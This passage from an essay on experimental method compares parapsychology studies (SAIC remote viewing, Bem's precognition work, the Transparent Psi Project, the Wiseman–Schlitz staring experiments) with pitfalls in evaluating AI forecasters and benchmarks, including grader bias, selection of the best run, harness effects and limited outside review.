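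Wrong resolutions hurt confident forecasters most. Suppose one forecaster gives 95% to an event and another gives 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier penalties are 0.0025 and 0.04, so the first forecaster's penalty is 0.0375 lower. If the tester wrongly records that the event did not happen, the penalties are 0.9025 and 0.64, and the first forecaster's is 0.2625 higher. That one error cancels the first forecaster's advantage from seven such questions resolved correctly.

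Question writers can prevent many disputes by naming the source that will settle each question and deciding the obvious borderline cases beforehand. For the remaining disputes, two people who haven't seen the forecasts can resolve each question separately. The tester can then report how often they disagreed and whether the ranking changes if the disputed questions are resolved the other way. Some projects now use language models to resolve questions. If the same model also makes the forecasts, it may misread a question the same way both times and get credit for the mistake.

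### People and AI models as graders

Written analysis leaves far more to the grader's judgment. A briefing might warn of "growing pressure on the governing coalition", which a grader could count as correct if the government falls, if a minister resigns, or if the coalition survives a difficult vote. A grader who knows the outcome will tend to interpret the sentence to fit it, just as visitors to a site did with a viewer's transcript. Hyman's control works here with little change. The tester tells half the graders the true outcome and the other half a false but believable one, then compares their ratings of the same briefing. The events must be obscure enough that the graders don't already know the outcome.

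Expert graders disagree with each other even when they don't know who wrote what. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to compare unlabeled work by AI systems and human professionals. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the human's in just under half of the comparisons. Two experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time, so one expert's verdict on one piece of work is weak evidence. An automated grader based on a language model agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

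The automated grader therefore seems almost as good as another expert and is much cheaper, but an agreement rate doesn't show which system the disagreements favor. Errors that favor each system equally often mostly cancel out over a large test, but if the grader favors long answers or answers in its own style, its errors all help the same system.

A larger test makes a grader's bias easier to mistake for a real difference between systems. Suppose two systems are equally good, but the grader picks the wordier one 55% of the time. After 100 comparisons, that preference is only one standard error from an even split and could easily be chance. After 2,000 comparisons, it is about 4.5 standard errors away and looks like proof that the wordier system is better. Hyman similarly warned that in parapsychology, any small mismatch between the real experiment and the statistical model will produce a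 significant result if there are enough trials.

Some biases are easy to measure. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers, then swapped their order and asked again. With a standard prompt, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time. Current models are far more capable, so we can infer little about them from that figure, but the test is easy enough to run on any grader. A tester can also check whether a grader favors longer answers by padding an answer with repetition and seeing whether its grade rises.

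Using one AI model to grade every system also repeats the problem of relying on May as the judge. The model's verdicts all share its quirks, so even thousands of them are not independent. Using models from several companies as graders, and having human experts check a sample of the grades, would at least show whether the ranking depends on the choice of grader.

### A decoy test for AI briefings

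A tester can judge a briefing by whether it points to what happened, rather than by whether it is "good". For example, an AI might write 40 briefings, each on a different upcoming event. For each event, the staff write down five possible outcomes. Before the event, when no one can know the answer, graders read the briefing and pick the outcome it points to most strongly. Later, the tester counts how often they picked the outcome that occurred.

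If the briefings contain no useful information and all five outcomes are equally likely, the graders should get 40 × 1/5 = 8 hits on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.5. The exact binomial probability of getting 12 or more hits by chance is 8.7%, and the probability of getting 13 or more is 4.3%, so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least 13 hits.

A system with a modest ability could easily fail this test. If its briefings led graders to the right outcome 30% of the time, it would reach 13 hits in only about 42% of tests. At 40%, it would pass about 87% of the time. Having the graders rank all five outcomes, as May did with pictures, would use more of the information in each briefing. An average rank of about 2.6 or better would then be significant.

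All of this depends on the decoys having been as plausible beforehand as the real outcome. SAIC's random draw guaranteed that, but nothing guarantees it for real events. If one of the five outcomes is obviously absurd and never happens, graders can rule it out and be right one time in four without using the briefing. Worthless briefings would then pass 18% of the time instead of 4%. With two absurd decoys, graders would average 13.3 hits, and worthless briefings would pass more than half the time.

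Numerical outcomes make this easier to control. If the event is next quarter's inflation figure, independent forecasters can divide the possible values into five ranges that each have a 20% chance. For other events, the staff have to write the possible outcomes in advance and in similar detail, because someone who already knows the result tends to describe it more precisely than the alternatives. The tester should also have a second group of graders choose without reading the briefings. If they get 12 hits from general knowledge, a score of 13 with the briefings doesn't show that the briefings helped, even though it beats the 8 expected by chance.

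The events must also be separate. Marks describes a 1976 experiment by Hastings and Hurt in which 36 people tried to describe one hidden site, a children's play area. Afterwards, 20 of them picked it from a list of six, when about 6 would be expected to by chance. Marks criticized the loose controls, but the number of participants is also misleading, because one die roll chose the site for all of them. If most people tend to imagine a play area, there was a one-in-six chance that the die would select the site they were already likely to describe. Forty briefings on the same election would have the same weakness.

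## Fixing the trials and the analysis in advance

Even with no leaks and a blind judge, a team can mistake luck for ability if it sees the scores before deciding which trials and calculations to report. The remedy is to preregister the test by publishing a dated plan before collecting any data.

### How choices made afterwards produce false successes

If a viewer has no ability, a properly run test at the 5% level will still succeed one time in 20. Researchers can raise those odds without inventing any data. One way is optional stopping, which means checking the results as they come in and ending the experiment when they look good. Someone who checks at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false success. Researchers can also drop bad trials for reasons they would have ignored after a good score, such as the viewer having a headache.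 They can leave failed experiments unpublished, or try several analyses and report the one that worked.

The last two are especially powerful. If there is no effect, each test has a 95% chance of finding nothing. The chance that 20 independent tests all find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false success is 64%.

Utts's requirements for a sound experiment prohibit three of these practices. Researchers must decide in advance when the experiment will stop, what would justify excluding a trial, and which analyses they will run. They may abort a session because the viewer feels ill, for example, but only if nobody involved in that decision knows the target. Rules for a single experiment can't prevent researchers from leaving whole failed experiments unpublished.

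Utts was satisfied that SAIC's Experiment One followed these rules. Each viewer completed ten trials in each of four conditions, and she found no mention of discarded sessions. But the planned analysis gave a separate effect size for each of the five viewers in each condition, or 20 results in all. With that many results, there is a 64% chance that at least one would look significant by luck, so a single striking result would be weak evidence.

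The stopping rule was less clear in Experiment 6, because nobody could know how many lucid dreams the viewers would have. The written report gave no rule, and May told Utts afterwards that the plan had been to include every session within a fixed period. The experiment ended after 21 trials with a p-value of 0.046. One more session with the target ranked fourth would have raised the p-value to about 0.07.

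Neither reviewer thought such choices explained the SAIC results as a whole. Hyman agreed that multiple testing and unpublished failures did not seem to account for them. May's list of ten experiments included several failures, which suggests that he wasn't hiding them. The p-value for Experiment 10 is also far too small to explain this way, because someone relying on luck would have to run about 11 million experiments to expect one result that strong.

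### Signs of psychic ability found afterwards

Hyman was more worried about what parapsychologists counted as success. In the 1930s J. B. Rhine, who ran card-guessing experiments, noticed that people often scored above chance in the first half of an experiment and below it in the second. The total could then be close to chance, but Rhine took the decline itself as a sign of psychic ability. Other researchers found declines within a single score sheet or from one experiment to the next, and some reported increases.

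Samuel Soal, who had failed to repeat Rhine's results, went back to his data and compared each guess with the cards before and after the intended one. He found two people whose guesses matched the card one or two places ahead, a pattern parapsychologists call displacement. They have also counted as evidence scores below chance and scores that varied unusually much or little.

Hyman found that people in some ganzfeld data scored above chance only on targets that the experimenters had already used. He suspected a fault in the experiment, but the psychologist Daryl Bem, who had given him the data, took the pattern as another peculiarity of psychic ability.

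If such signs are independent and each appears by chance 5% of the time, a researcher looking for ten of them has a 40% chance of finding at least one by luck, and a researcher looking for 90 has a 99% chance. A missing sign never counts against the claim, either. One SAIC experiment found a significant overall effect but no decline, and nobody treated the missing decline as a failure. If high scores, low scores and uneven average scores all count as support, the experiment doesn't test psychic ability, because no result can count against it.

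### Bem's experiments and the preregistered replication

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments on precognition with more than 1,000 participants. Eight gave statistically significant results. In the first, 100 Cornell students each completed 36 trials at a computer. The screen showed two curtains, and the student clicked on the one that seemed to hide a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the click. Students chose the correct side 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures (p = 0.01) and 49.8% of the time for all other pictures.

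Critics complained that Bem had no detailed analysis plan, according to *Registered reports*, a history of journals that review a study's plan before its results exist. Some details of the first experiment suggest its design changed along the way. Forty students each saw 12 erotic pictures mixed with negative and neutral ones, while the other 60 each saw 18 mixed with pleasant ones. Bem had also started showing men more explicit pictures, because an earlier experiment had found an effect only in women.

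The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack obtained Bem's raw data and tried to explain the results in *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (Replication Index, 2018). Optional stopping alone could not explain them, since only 30% of experiments reached significance in a simulation where researchers could stop anywhere between 50 and 200 participants. If Bem had hidden failed experiments, he would have needed to run about 180 experiments with 18,000 participants, which would have cost him $90,000.

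Schimmack then noticed that the effects were strongest at the start. Among the first 50 participants, eight of ten tests were significant. Nine of the ten tests had data from later participants, and none of those nine was significant for the next 50. We would expect this pattern if Bem had abandoned experiments that began badly and continued the ones that began well. Bem told the journalist Daniel Engber in 2017 that when an experiment was going nowhere, "I would abandon it and restart it with changes". He had not kept close track of which experiments he discarded.

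Restarting an experiment after a poor start requires discarding far fewer trials than hiding finished experiments does. If someone tosses a fair coin 20 times, starts over whenever fewer than 12 tosses are heads, and otherwise continues to 100 tosses, they will report nearly 53 heads on average, counting the first 20 tosses. They will have discarded only about 60 tosses on average.

Nobody can prove this happened, because no list of the abandoned starts exists. The later participants' results also slightly favored Bem's hypothesis, and their combined result was significant. Schimmack saw signs of selection there too, but a believer could see a small real effect. Deciding between these explanations required new data collected under a fixed plan.

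Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, preregistered three attempts to repeat another of Bem's experiments, which tested whether an exercise done after a memory test can improve the score on that test. The attempts had 150 participants in all, enough for about an 85% chance of detecting an effect as large as Bem's average. Their combined results showed no significant effect (p = 0.83).

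The Transparent Psi Project repeated the curtain experiment at a far larger scale. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes how 29 experts agreed on the design beforehand, including 15 who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who did not. The team planned to check the results at up to five points, the first after 37,836 trials with erotic pictures and the last after 136,080, and to stop early only if four statistical tests all supported the same conclusion. Repeated checking did no harm because the team fixed the checkpoints in advance and set strict thresholds. In simulations, the design wrongly supported precognition less than once in 5,000 runs and detected a true success rate of 51% more than 95% of the time.

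The plan also covered participants who quit partway through. If someone could leave after a lucky streak and keep a high average, the results would be biased, so the team counted every completed trial equally. Software sent the data straight to a public website, and outside auditors checked the work. The team had written its conclusions for each possible outcome before collecting any data.

The 2,115 participants chose correctly 49.89% of the time, which is about 42 fewer hits than expected by chance. At Bem's rate, they would have had about 1,160 more than expected. All four tests gave the same result at the first checkpoint, so the experiment ended there.

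This is the clearest test available of what fixing the analysis in advance changes, although the project also used other laboratories and other erotic pictures, and sometimes tested several people in one room. The believers on the panel had accepted those changes before anyone knew the results, so they could not easily blame the changes afterwards. The project would probably have missed a hit rate as low as 50.2%, but its results ruled out anything close to Bem's 53.1%.

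Preregistration doesn't stop researchers from looking for other patterns once the planned test fails. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, call this "post-confirmatory hypothesizing" and tried it themselves. Their first online study found no precognition, but in one of six sets of trials people scored below chance, at 49.48% (p = 0.042). With six sets to choose from, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time.

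They preregistered this pattern as the hypothesis for a second study of 127,000 trials. It appeared again, at 49.65%, with a p-value of 0.013. They then ran a third study of 217,800 trials and got 50.07%. If they had stopped after the second study, they could have announced a preregistered confirmation of psychic avoidance. Chance alone gives a p-value that low about once in 77 tests, so even a preregistered success needs repeating when the claim is very unlikely to begin with.

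### The best of many models, prompts or runs

AI developers routinely do something similar to Bem's restarts when they try different models and prompts, drop the weak ones and continue with the best. This is sensible engineering, but the score they used to choose a system will usually be higher than its real performance justifies.

Suppose the 274 bots in Metaculus's summer contest were equally skilled, and their scores differed only by luck, following a normal curve. The winner would be expected to score about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. A particular bot would have only about a 1 in 390 chance of scoring that high, so the result would look like strong evidence of skill to anyone who didn't know about the other 273. But the chance that at least one of the 274 would do so is 1 − (389/390)²⁷⁴, or about 50%. Even with fewer attempts, the best score is well above the mean, by an average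 of 1.2 standard deviations for five attempts and 1.9 for 20. Real bots often use the same underlying models and so share some of their luck, which would make the winner's lead smaller.

A contest's winners can be checked against the results of the next one. Alexander compared the top ten in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup with the standings partway through the summer. Two people and two AI systems were in the top ten again. Among 300 equally skilled entrants, there would be fewer than one repeat on average, so the rankings reflect skill. But the Preseen bot that came third in spring had fallen to 40th.

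*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best-scoring one, so the public didn't see the other attempts. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, enough to win about 57% of comparisons against an otherwise equal model. Part of such a gain can be genuine if some versions are better than others. But only a few favored companies could test this way on a large scale, so a company with weaker models could outrank one that had submitted a single version.

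The usual correction for multiple tests divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Cassi AI's p-value of 0.004 against the market price on ForecastBench would pass this correction if Cassi were the best of up to 12 entries, but not if it were the best of the 527 that Dominus examined. Dominus didn't correct the p-value because other people had already singled out Cassi. But they had singled it out for its high ranking in July, and Dominus's August data probably included many of the same questions. Cassi's score on questions asked after July would be better evidence.

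### Betting everything on one election

A forecaster can also improve its chance of coming first by giving worse forecasts. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test that starts in September 2024 and asks about US politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election.

Suppose each party has a 50% chance of winning. Every question in the test is about an event with a 90% chance of happening if the Republicans win and a 10% chance if the Democrats win. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler assumes a Republican victory and answers 90%. If the Republicans win, the gambler's expected score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, far better than the honest forecaster's 0.25. If they lose, it is 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.73. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler comes first half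 the time. If a second gambler bets on the Democrats, one of the two will always beat the honest forecaster.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. The winning gambler is badly calibrated, because over many elections the gambler's 90% forecasts would come true only half the time. A single test can't reveal this, because after a Republican victory about 90% of the events do happen.

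Some people gamble like this on purpose. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers that maximized the chance of winning, at the expense of accuracy on individual questions. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether language models do this, but a model can benefit without a strategy. When a tester compares many models with different biases, the top scorer is likely to be one whose overconfidence happened to match events.

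Adding more questions about 2025 wouldn't help, because they would depend on the same election. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods. Each period must also have its own forecast deadline, so that the election is still undecided at only one of those deadlines.

### Trading records as evidence

The founder of Preseen told Alexander in 2026 that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, multiplying the money by about 57,000. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this by luck. So if the account is complete, luck is a poor explanation unless tens of thousands of people tried. Another founder's claim of beating the stock market by 25% is much weaker evidence, because a few traders out of hundreds could do that by luck.

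The $35 might have been the first deposit or what remained of a larger sum after earlier losses. There might also have been other accounts that lost money. A buyer should therefore ask for the full history of every account, including deposits.

Even a complete record would not show that the AI forecasts better than the best people. Alexander points out that software can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced contracts, even if a few thousand dollars of trading may be enough to correct each price. A human expert might be able to spot the same errors but lack the time to search so many markets. The founder also told Alexander that the AI couldn't repeat the feat because it had already taken most of the easy money.

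### What to write down before testing an AI system

A plan for a live test might contain these commitments.

| Decision | Example of a commitment | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | All 300 questions that an outside writer submits by March 1, each with a deadline before September | Dropping questions that went badly |
| Model version | One exact version, with no upgrades | Switching to a better model halfway |
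| Harness | A saved copy of every prompt, tool and setting | Adjusting the prompts as results arrive |
| Number of runs | Five per question, using the median forecast | Reporting the luckiest run |
| Score | Brier score, compared with the market price at the same hour | Choosing the most flattering measure |
| Stopping date | September 30, whatever the results | Ending the test on a lucky streak |

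The plan should also specify what happens when the software crashes or the model refuses to answer. Otherwise the tester could rerun only the questions where the failure hurt the score. One simple rule is to record a failed run as a forecast of 50%.

The plan has to specify the score because different scores can favor different forecasters. The Center for AI Safety's 2024 bot beat the Metaculus crowd on accuracy but not on Brier score. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, with a separate question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster looks worse on calibration, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, not one in ten. But the second set of forecasts is more useful,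 and its Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099).

A private plan gives little protection, since a company could write 20 and publish the one that worked. The company should post its plan on a public registry and send the forecasts to an outside party as the system makes them, much as the Transparent Psi Project did with its data.

The tester can still look for unplanned patterns afterwards, as long as the report labels them as unplanned. Alexander guessed that bots might be slightly ahead of people in finance, partly because Preseen's bot had won a finance tournament. A tester could check this by making it the main hypothesis in the next season's plan and using new questions.

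## Who runs the test, and whether outsiders can repeat it

A result may depend on who runs the test. Some parapsychologists regularly get positive results and others almost never do, even when they follow the same written procedure. Parapsychologists call this an experimenter effect, whether they attribute it to unintended cues, differences in skill or care, or the experimenter's own psychic influence.

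The most familiar problem is unintended cues. An experimenter who knows the target may lean forward when the viewer correctly mentions water. The remedy is to ensure that nobody the viewer meets knows the target.

Skill and care are harder to assess. One experimenter may put nervous volunteers at ease, while another makes fewer mistakes copying data. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimenter Effects in Psi Research* collects tests of whether an experimenter's manner affects volunteers' scores, and the results are mixed. In a 1975 experiment, volunteers who met a friendly experimenter scored above chance, and those who met an abrupt one scored below it. In a 1999 experiment, friendliness made no significant difference, and volunteers who had almost no personal contact did slightly better.

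If psychic powers exist, an experimenter who badly wants a positive result might unconsciously use them to get one. Parapsychologists call this "experimenter psi", and the idea is peculiar to their field. Walls and blindfolds supposedly don't stop it, so no protocol can rule it out.

### One protocol, two experimenters

Richard Wiseman and Marilyn Schlitz had each tested whether people can sense an unseen person staring at them. Wiseman is the sceptic who later reconstructed Experiment One, and Schlitz is a parapsychologist who accepts psychic ability. Only Schlitz got positive results, so they decided to run the experiment together to find out why.

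*Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* describes the first study Wiseman and Schlitz ran together, at Wiseman's laboratory in October 1995. Each volunteer sat alone, wearing electrodes that recorded the skin's electrical resistance, which changes with arousal. In each of 32 thirty-second trials, the experimenter, in a room about 20 meters away, either watched the volunteer on a television screen or looked away. Wiseman and Schlitz each tested 16 people, using the same equipment and procedure.

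Schlitz's volunteers reacted differently when she stared at them (p = 0.04), and Wiseman's did not (p = 0.64). A direct comparison of the two groups gave a p-value of 0.17, so the results are not clear evidence of an experimenter effect. One result can fall below 0.05 and another above it without any real difference between them, as in Utts's example of the two birth trials.

The two authors doubted that a flaw in the procedure explained Schlitz's result, since such a flaw should have affected both groups. They admitted that either of them could have cheated, although each took home a copy of all the data every day. They had not assigned the volunteers at random; most people went to whichever experimenter was free. Schlitz's volunteers expressed more belief in psychic powers than the other group (p = 0.07), but they answered those questions after meeting her, so her manner may have influenced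 their answers.

In the second study, at Schlitz's laboratory, Schlitz and Wiseman each tested 35 volunteers. Her group had an effect size of 0.33 (p = 0.05) and his had 0.07 (p = 0.69). Each effect size has a standard error of about 0.17, so chance could again account for the gap. According to the Psi Encyclopedia, which cites a personal communication from Schlitz, it is unclear whether her volunteers' arousal went up or down when she stared at them. The test counted a change in either direction as a success, but a decrease would contradict the first study.

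*Of two minds*, by Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, reports a third study that tried to separate the possible causes. An experimenter might affect the volunteer while greeting them or while staring at them, and in the earlier studies the same person had done both. This time a research assistant randomly divided 100 volunteers among the four combinations of greeter and starer. The two experimenters opened one envelope to learn who would greet the volunteer. Once the volunteer was inside a steel-walled chamber, they opened a second envelope to learn who would stare.

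If Schlitz's success came from how she treated people, the volunteers she greeted should have scored higher, whoever stared at them. If it came from her staring, those she stared at should have scored higher. The Parapsychological Association's *Proceedings of Presented Papers* (2005) reports that neither the greeter (p = 0.50) nor the starer (p = 0.64) made a significant difference. On a scale where 0 meant no reaction to staring, the average for all 100 people was 0.007, with a standard error of about 0.1.

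Schlitz filled both roles for 25 volunteers, and their effect size was −0.03. With so few people, the 95% range is wide, from about −0.42 to 0.36, but it just excludes 0.38, the average effect for her volunteers in the first two studies.

Schlitz and colleagues left two explanations open. Chance or a hidden flaw may have produced the earlier results, or the effect may be real and something in the third study, such as the experimenters' fading enthusiasm, disrupted it. They predicted that sceptics would prefer the first explanation and proponents the second. The first is more convincing because the earlier studies had not shown a reliable difference between the two experimenters, and the effect vanished when the researchers used better equipment and assigned the volunteers at random.

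### Why experimenter psi makes a failure uninformative

The Psi Encyclopedia offers another explanation for the third study. Wiseman took part in many of the sessions in which Schlitz greeted or stared, so his "negative" psychic influence may have canceled her positive one. In the first study, he supposedly took no part in her sessions. But that study took place in his laboratory, and Schlitz had to fetch the order of the trials from his office. The explanation works only if his influence requires closer involvement than that, and nobody had specified how close before the third study failed.

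A failed replication normally counts against a claim because failure is more likely if the claim is false. Suppose a well-run replication succeeds 80% of the time if an ability is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. It would then fail 20% of the time if the ability is real and 95% of the time if it isn't, so failure is almost five times as likely without the ability.

If a sceptic's presence can suppress the ability, a sceptic's experiment will fail about 95% of the time whether or not the ability exists, so its failure is not evidence either way. A proponent's success would still count as evidence for the ability.

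Experimenter psi, the idea that a researcher's own psychic influence can affect the results, also undermines the successes. If Edwin May's hopes could raise the scores at SAIC, a good score would not show that the viewers could describe anything, because the ability might have been May's.

Parapsychologists can test a more limited version of the idea by predicting beforehand who will succeed. In a 1953 experiment, West and Fisk each prepared sealed decks of cards and mailed them to people who tried to guess the order. People scored well above chance on the decks prepared by Fisk, who had a record of positive results, and close to chance on West's. In 2003 Watt and Ramakers had nine experimenters who believed in the paranormal and five who did not run the same task with volunteers, and the believers' volunteers scored significantly higher. The evidence would be stronger if proponents named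 the experimenters whose failure they would accept before a large new experiment began.

Other sciences have dropped findings that only some researchers could reproduce. Hyman recalls that Soviet scientists once announced a phenomenon called mitogenetic radiation. Some Western laboratories confirmed it, some got mixed results, and many found nothing. Researchers, including those in the Soviet Union, eventually gave up on it because nobody could specify the conditions under which it would appear.

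### One laboratory, working in secret

No independent laboratory had repeated SAIC's experiments when the reviewers read them in 1995, mainly because of secrecy. Until about the last year of the program, its reports did not go through peer review, and other researchers could not try out the new methods. After more than twenty years, the program had produced ten experiments that Hyman considered adequate. He also noted that May had to include questions that interested his sponsors, which spread the program's limited resources over too many topics.

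The ten experiments shared a laboratory, a basic procedure, investigators, viewers and targets. Repeating an experiment under the same conditions reduces the role of luck, but it also repeats any hidden flaw. More trials then make the flaw look more like a real effect, because Z grows with √n. A flaw that produces an effect size of 0.2 gives a Z of 2 after 100 trials and 4 after 400.

Reusing the same viewers and targets was practical because experienced viewers were more likely to do well and the staff knew the pictures. But if the random draw slightly favored a few pictures, viewers who saw the target after each session could learn which ones and benefit in every experiment that used that pool. New viewers with a new set of pictures would not have the same advantage.

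Some flaws are found only after outsiders have examined a design for years. For four years, ganzfeld researchers maintained that their procedure ruled out ordinary explanations. Then Hyman and a few parapsychologists independently noticed a problem with using a single set of pictures. The receiver judged the same copy of the target that the sender had handled, and handling can leave marks.

Fraud can be just as hard to find. Critics suspected Samuel Soal of faking some of his card-guessing experiments, but their theories required several accomplices, some of them prominent. The parapsychologist Betty Markwick eventually found that Soal had used a simple method that needed no accomplice and that no critic had thought of. There is no evidence of fraud at SAIC, but this history explains why Hyman's failure to find a flaw there did not reassure him.

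Utts answered the lack of replication by pointing to other laboratories that had found effects of similar size, mainly in ganzfeld experiments. Those experiments use a different procedure from remote viewing. They were also not entirely separate from the program, because a University of Edinburgh group got its positive ganzfeld results under a subcontract from SAIC.

### Reviewers with a record

Both reviewers had long been involved with the subject. Utts states in her lecture slides that she was a visiting scientist in the SRI program from 1987 to 1989 and a consultant until the program ended in 1995, so she was still a consultant when she reviewed it. Hyman had been publishing criticisms of ganzfeld experiments since at least 1985, and in 1994 a psychology journal published his comments on the latest ones.

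Neither reviewer's history refutes their claims. Anyone with the ranks can recalculate Utts's p-values, and anyone with the ganzfeld data can check whether the hits came only on repeated targets, as Hyman reported. A reviewer's history matters more when readers have to rely on the reviewer's personal judgment, which they can't recalculate. Utts based her conclusion partly on visits to several laboratories, where she had seen the precautions against cheating. Hyman suspected hidden flaws partly because earlier experiments had turned out to have them.

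Hyman had already shown a better way for opponents to work. In 1985 the *Journal of Parapsychology* published his critique of the ganzfeld experiments and a reply from Charles Honorton, a leading ganzfeld researcher. The two men then wrote a joint communiqué in 1986 instead of continuing the exchange. They agreed that selective reporting and repeated analysis could not reasonably explain the overall results, but disagreed about whether the results were evidence of psychic ability. They left that question to future experiments by a wider range of investigators.

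They then agreed that researchers running those experiments should guard against leakage and fraud, describe how they selected targets, document the full procedure, and state in advance which statistical tests they would use. An objection on any of these points would then rest on a standard both sides had accepted before they knew the results.

Honorton's automated experiments were designed to remove the flaws on Hyman's list. Hyman conceded that they removed all but one, which concerned how carefully the researchers had checked their randomization, but he still did not accept the results as proof. In their communiqué, the two men had agreed on how to run an experiment but not on what conclusion a particular result would require. The Transparent Psi Project later addressed this by writing its conclusions for each outcome in advance.

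### How the setup changes an AI system's score

A tester's wording can influence a language model's answer, as GPT-4o's changed answer about the Biden–Xi meeting showed, even when the model receives only text and can't detect the tester's posture or tone of voice. A tester who knows the right answer can also keep rephrasing a question, perhaps without noticing, until the model gives that answer. Fixed prompts, written by someone who doesn't know the outcome, prevent this.

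Skill has a larger effect because the harness depends on it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goals, so an AI system has to work out both by trial and error. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tests models with its own Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with that harness in September 2026. The same model scored 99.9% with a Provider Adapter, a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

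OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher score in its opening summary and says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. An October 2026 report by EconoTimes adds that the lower score came from the maximum reasoning effort, the setting that allows the model the most computation for thinking. The higher score came from a lower effort setting, so extra thinking does not explain the gap.

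In November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Model | Standard harness | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
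| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |

Upgrading the model raised the standard score by 7.6 points, while changing the setup added about four times as much. Testing one company's model in its own harness and a rival's in the standard one would therefore mostly measure the difference between the harnesses.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the contrast in its title, since the model solved well over half the benchmark without the adapted setup. The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapted score is a better guide to what customers would get if they can use the same setup. A company selling an AI forecaster should report both scores, along with the effort setting and the cost per question.

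The skill that goes into a harness is much less of a problem than the skill of a gifted experimenter, because a harness is code that a developer can give to others. *Tacit Knowledge in Remote Staring Research* records interviews with Schlitz and Wiseman about how they ran their sessions, held to find any unwritten habits that mattered. If a sceptic runs the developer's harness on the same model version and can't get a similar score, something is wrong with the original claim, and nobody would attribute the failure to the sceptic's attitude.

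### What outsiders may see

Other claims about AI concern events inside a company, so only people with access to its records can check them. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate of how much faster the AI company Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

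It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast was also plausible. One index of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate depended heavily on the method, and other reasonable analyses of the index gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

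According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions, so outsiders can't examine it. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reader would be especially useful here because another expert might interpret the same evidence differently.

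METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

An earlier review had weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact or veto their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness because reviewers who see little confidential information have less to redact.

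Outside review can expose problems even when some of the evidence stays secret. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. After reading the private version, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. METR (2026) had already found in May that the previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample.

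Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two general reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are real, but they also make it easy for a company to withhold something merely embarrassing, and a reader can't tell the difference. Anthropic accepts that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they should not own shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators also received company equipment and office space. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

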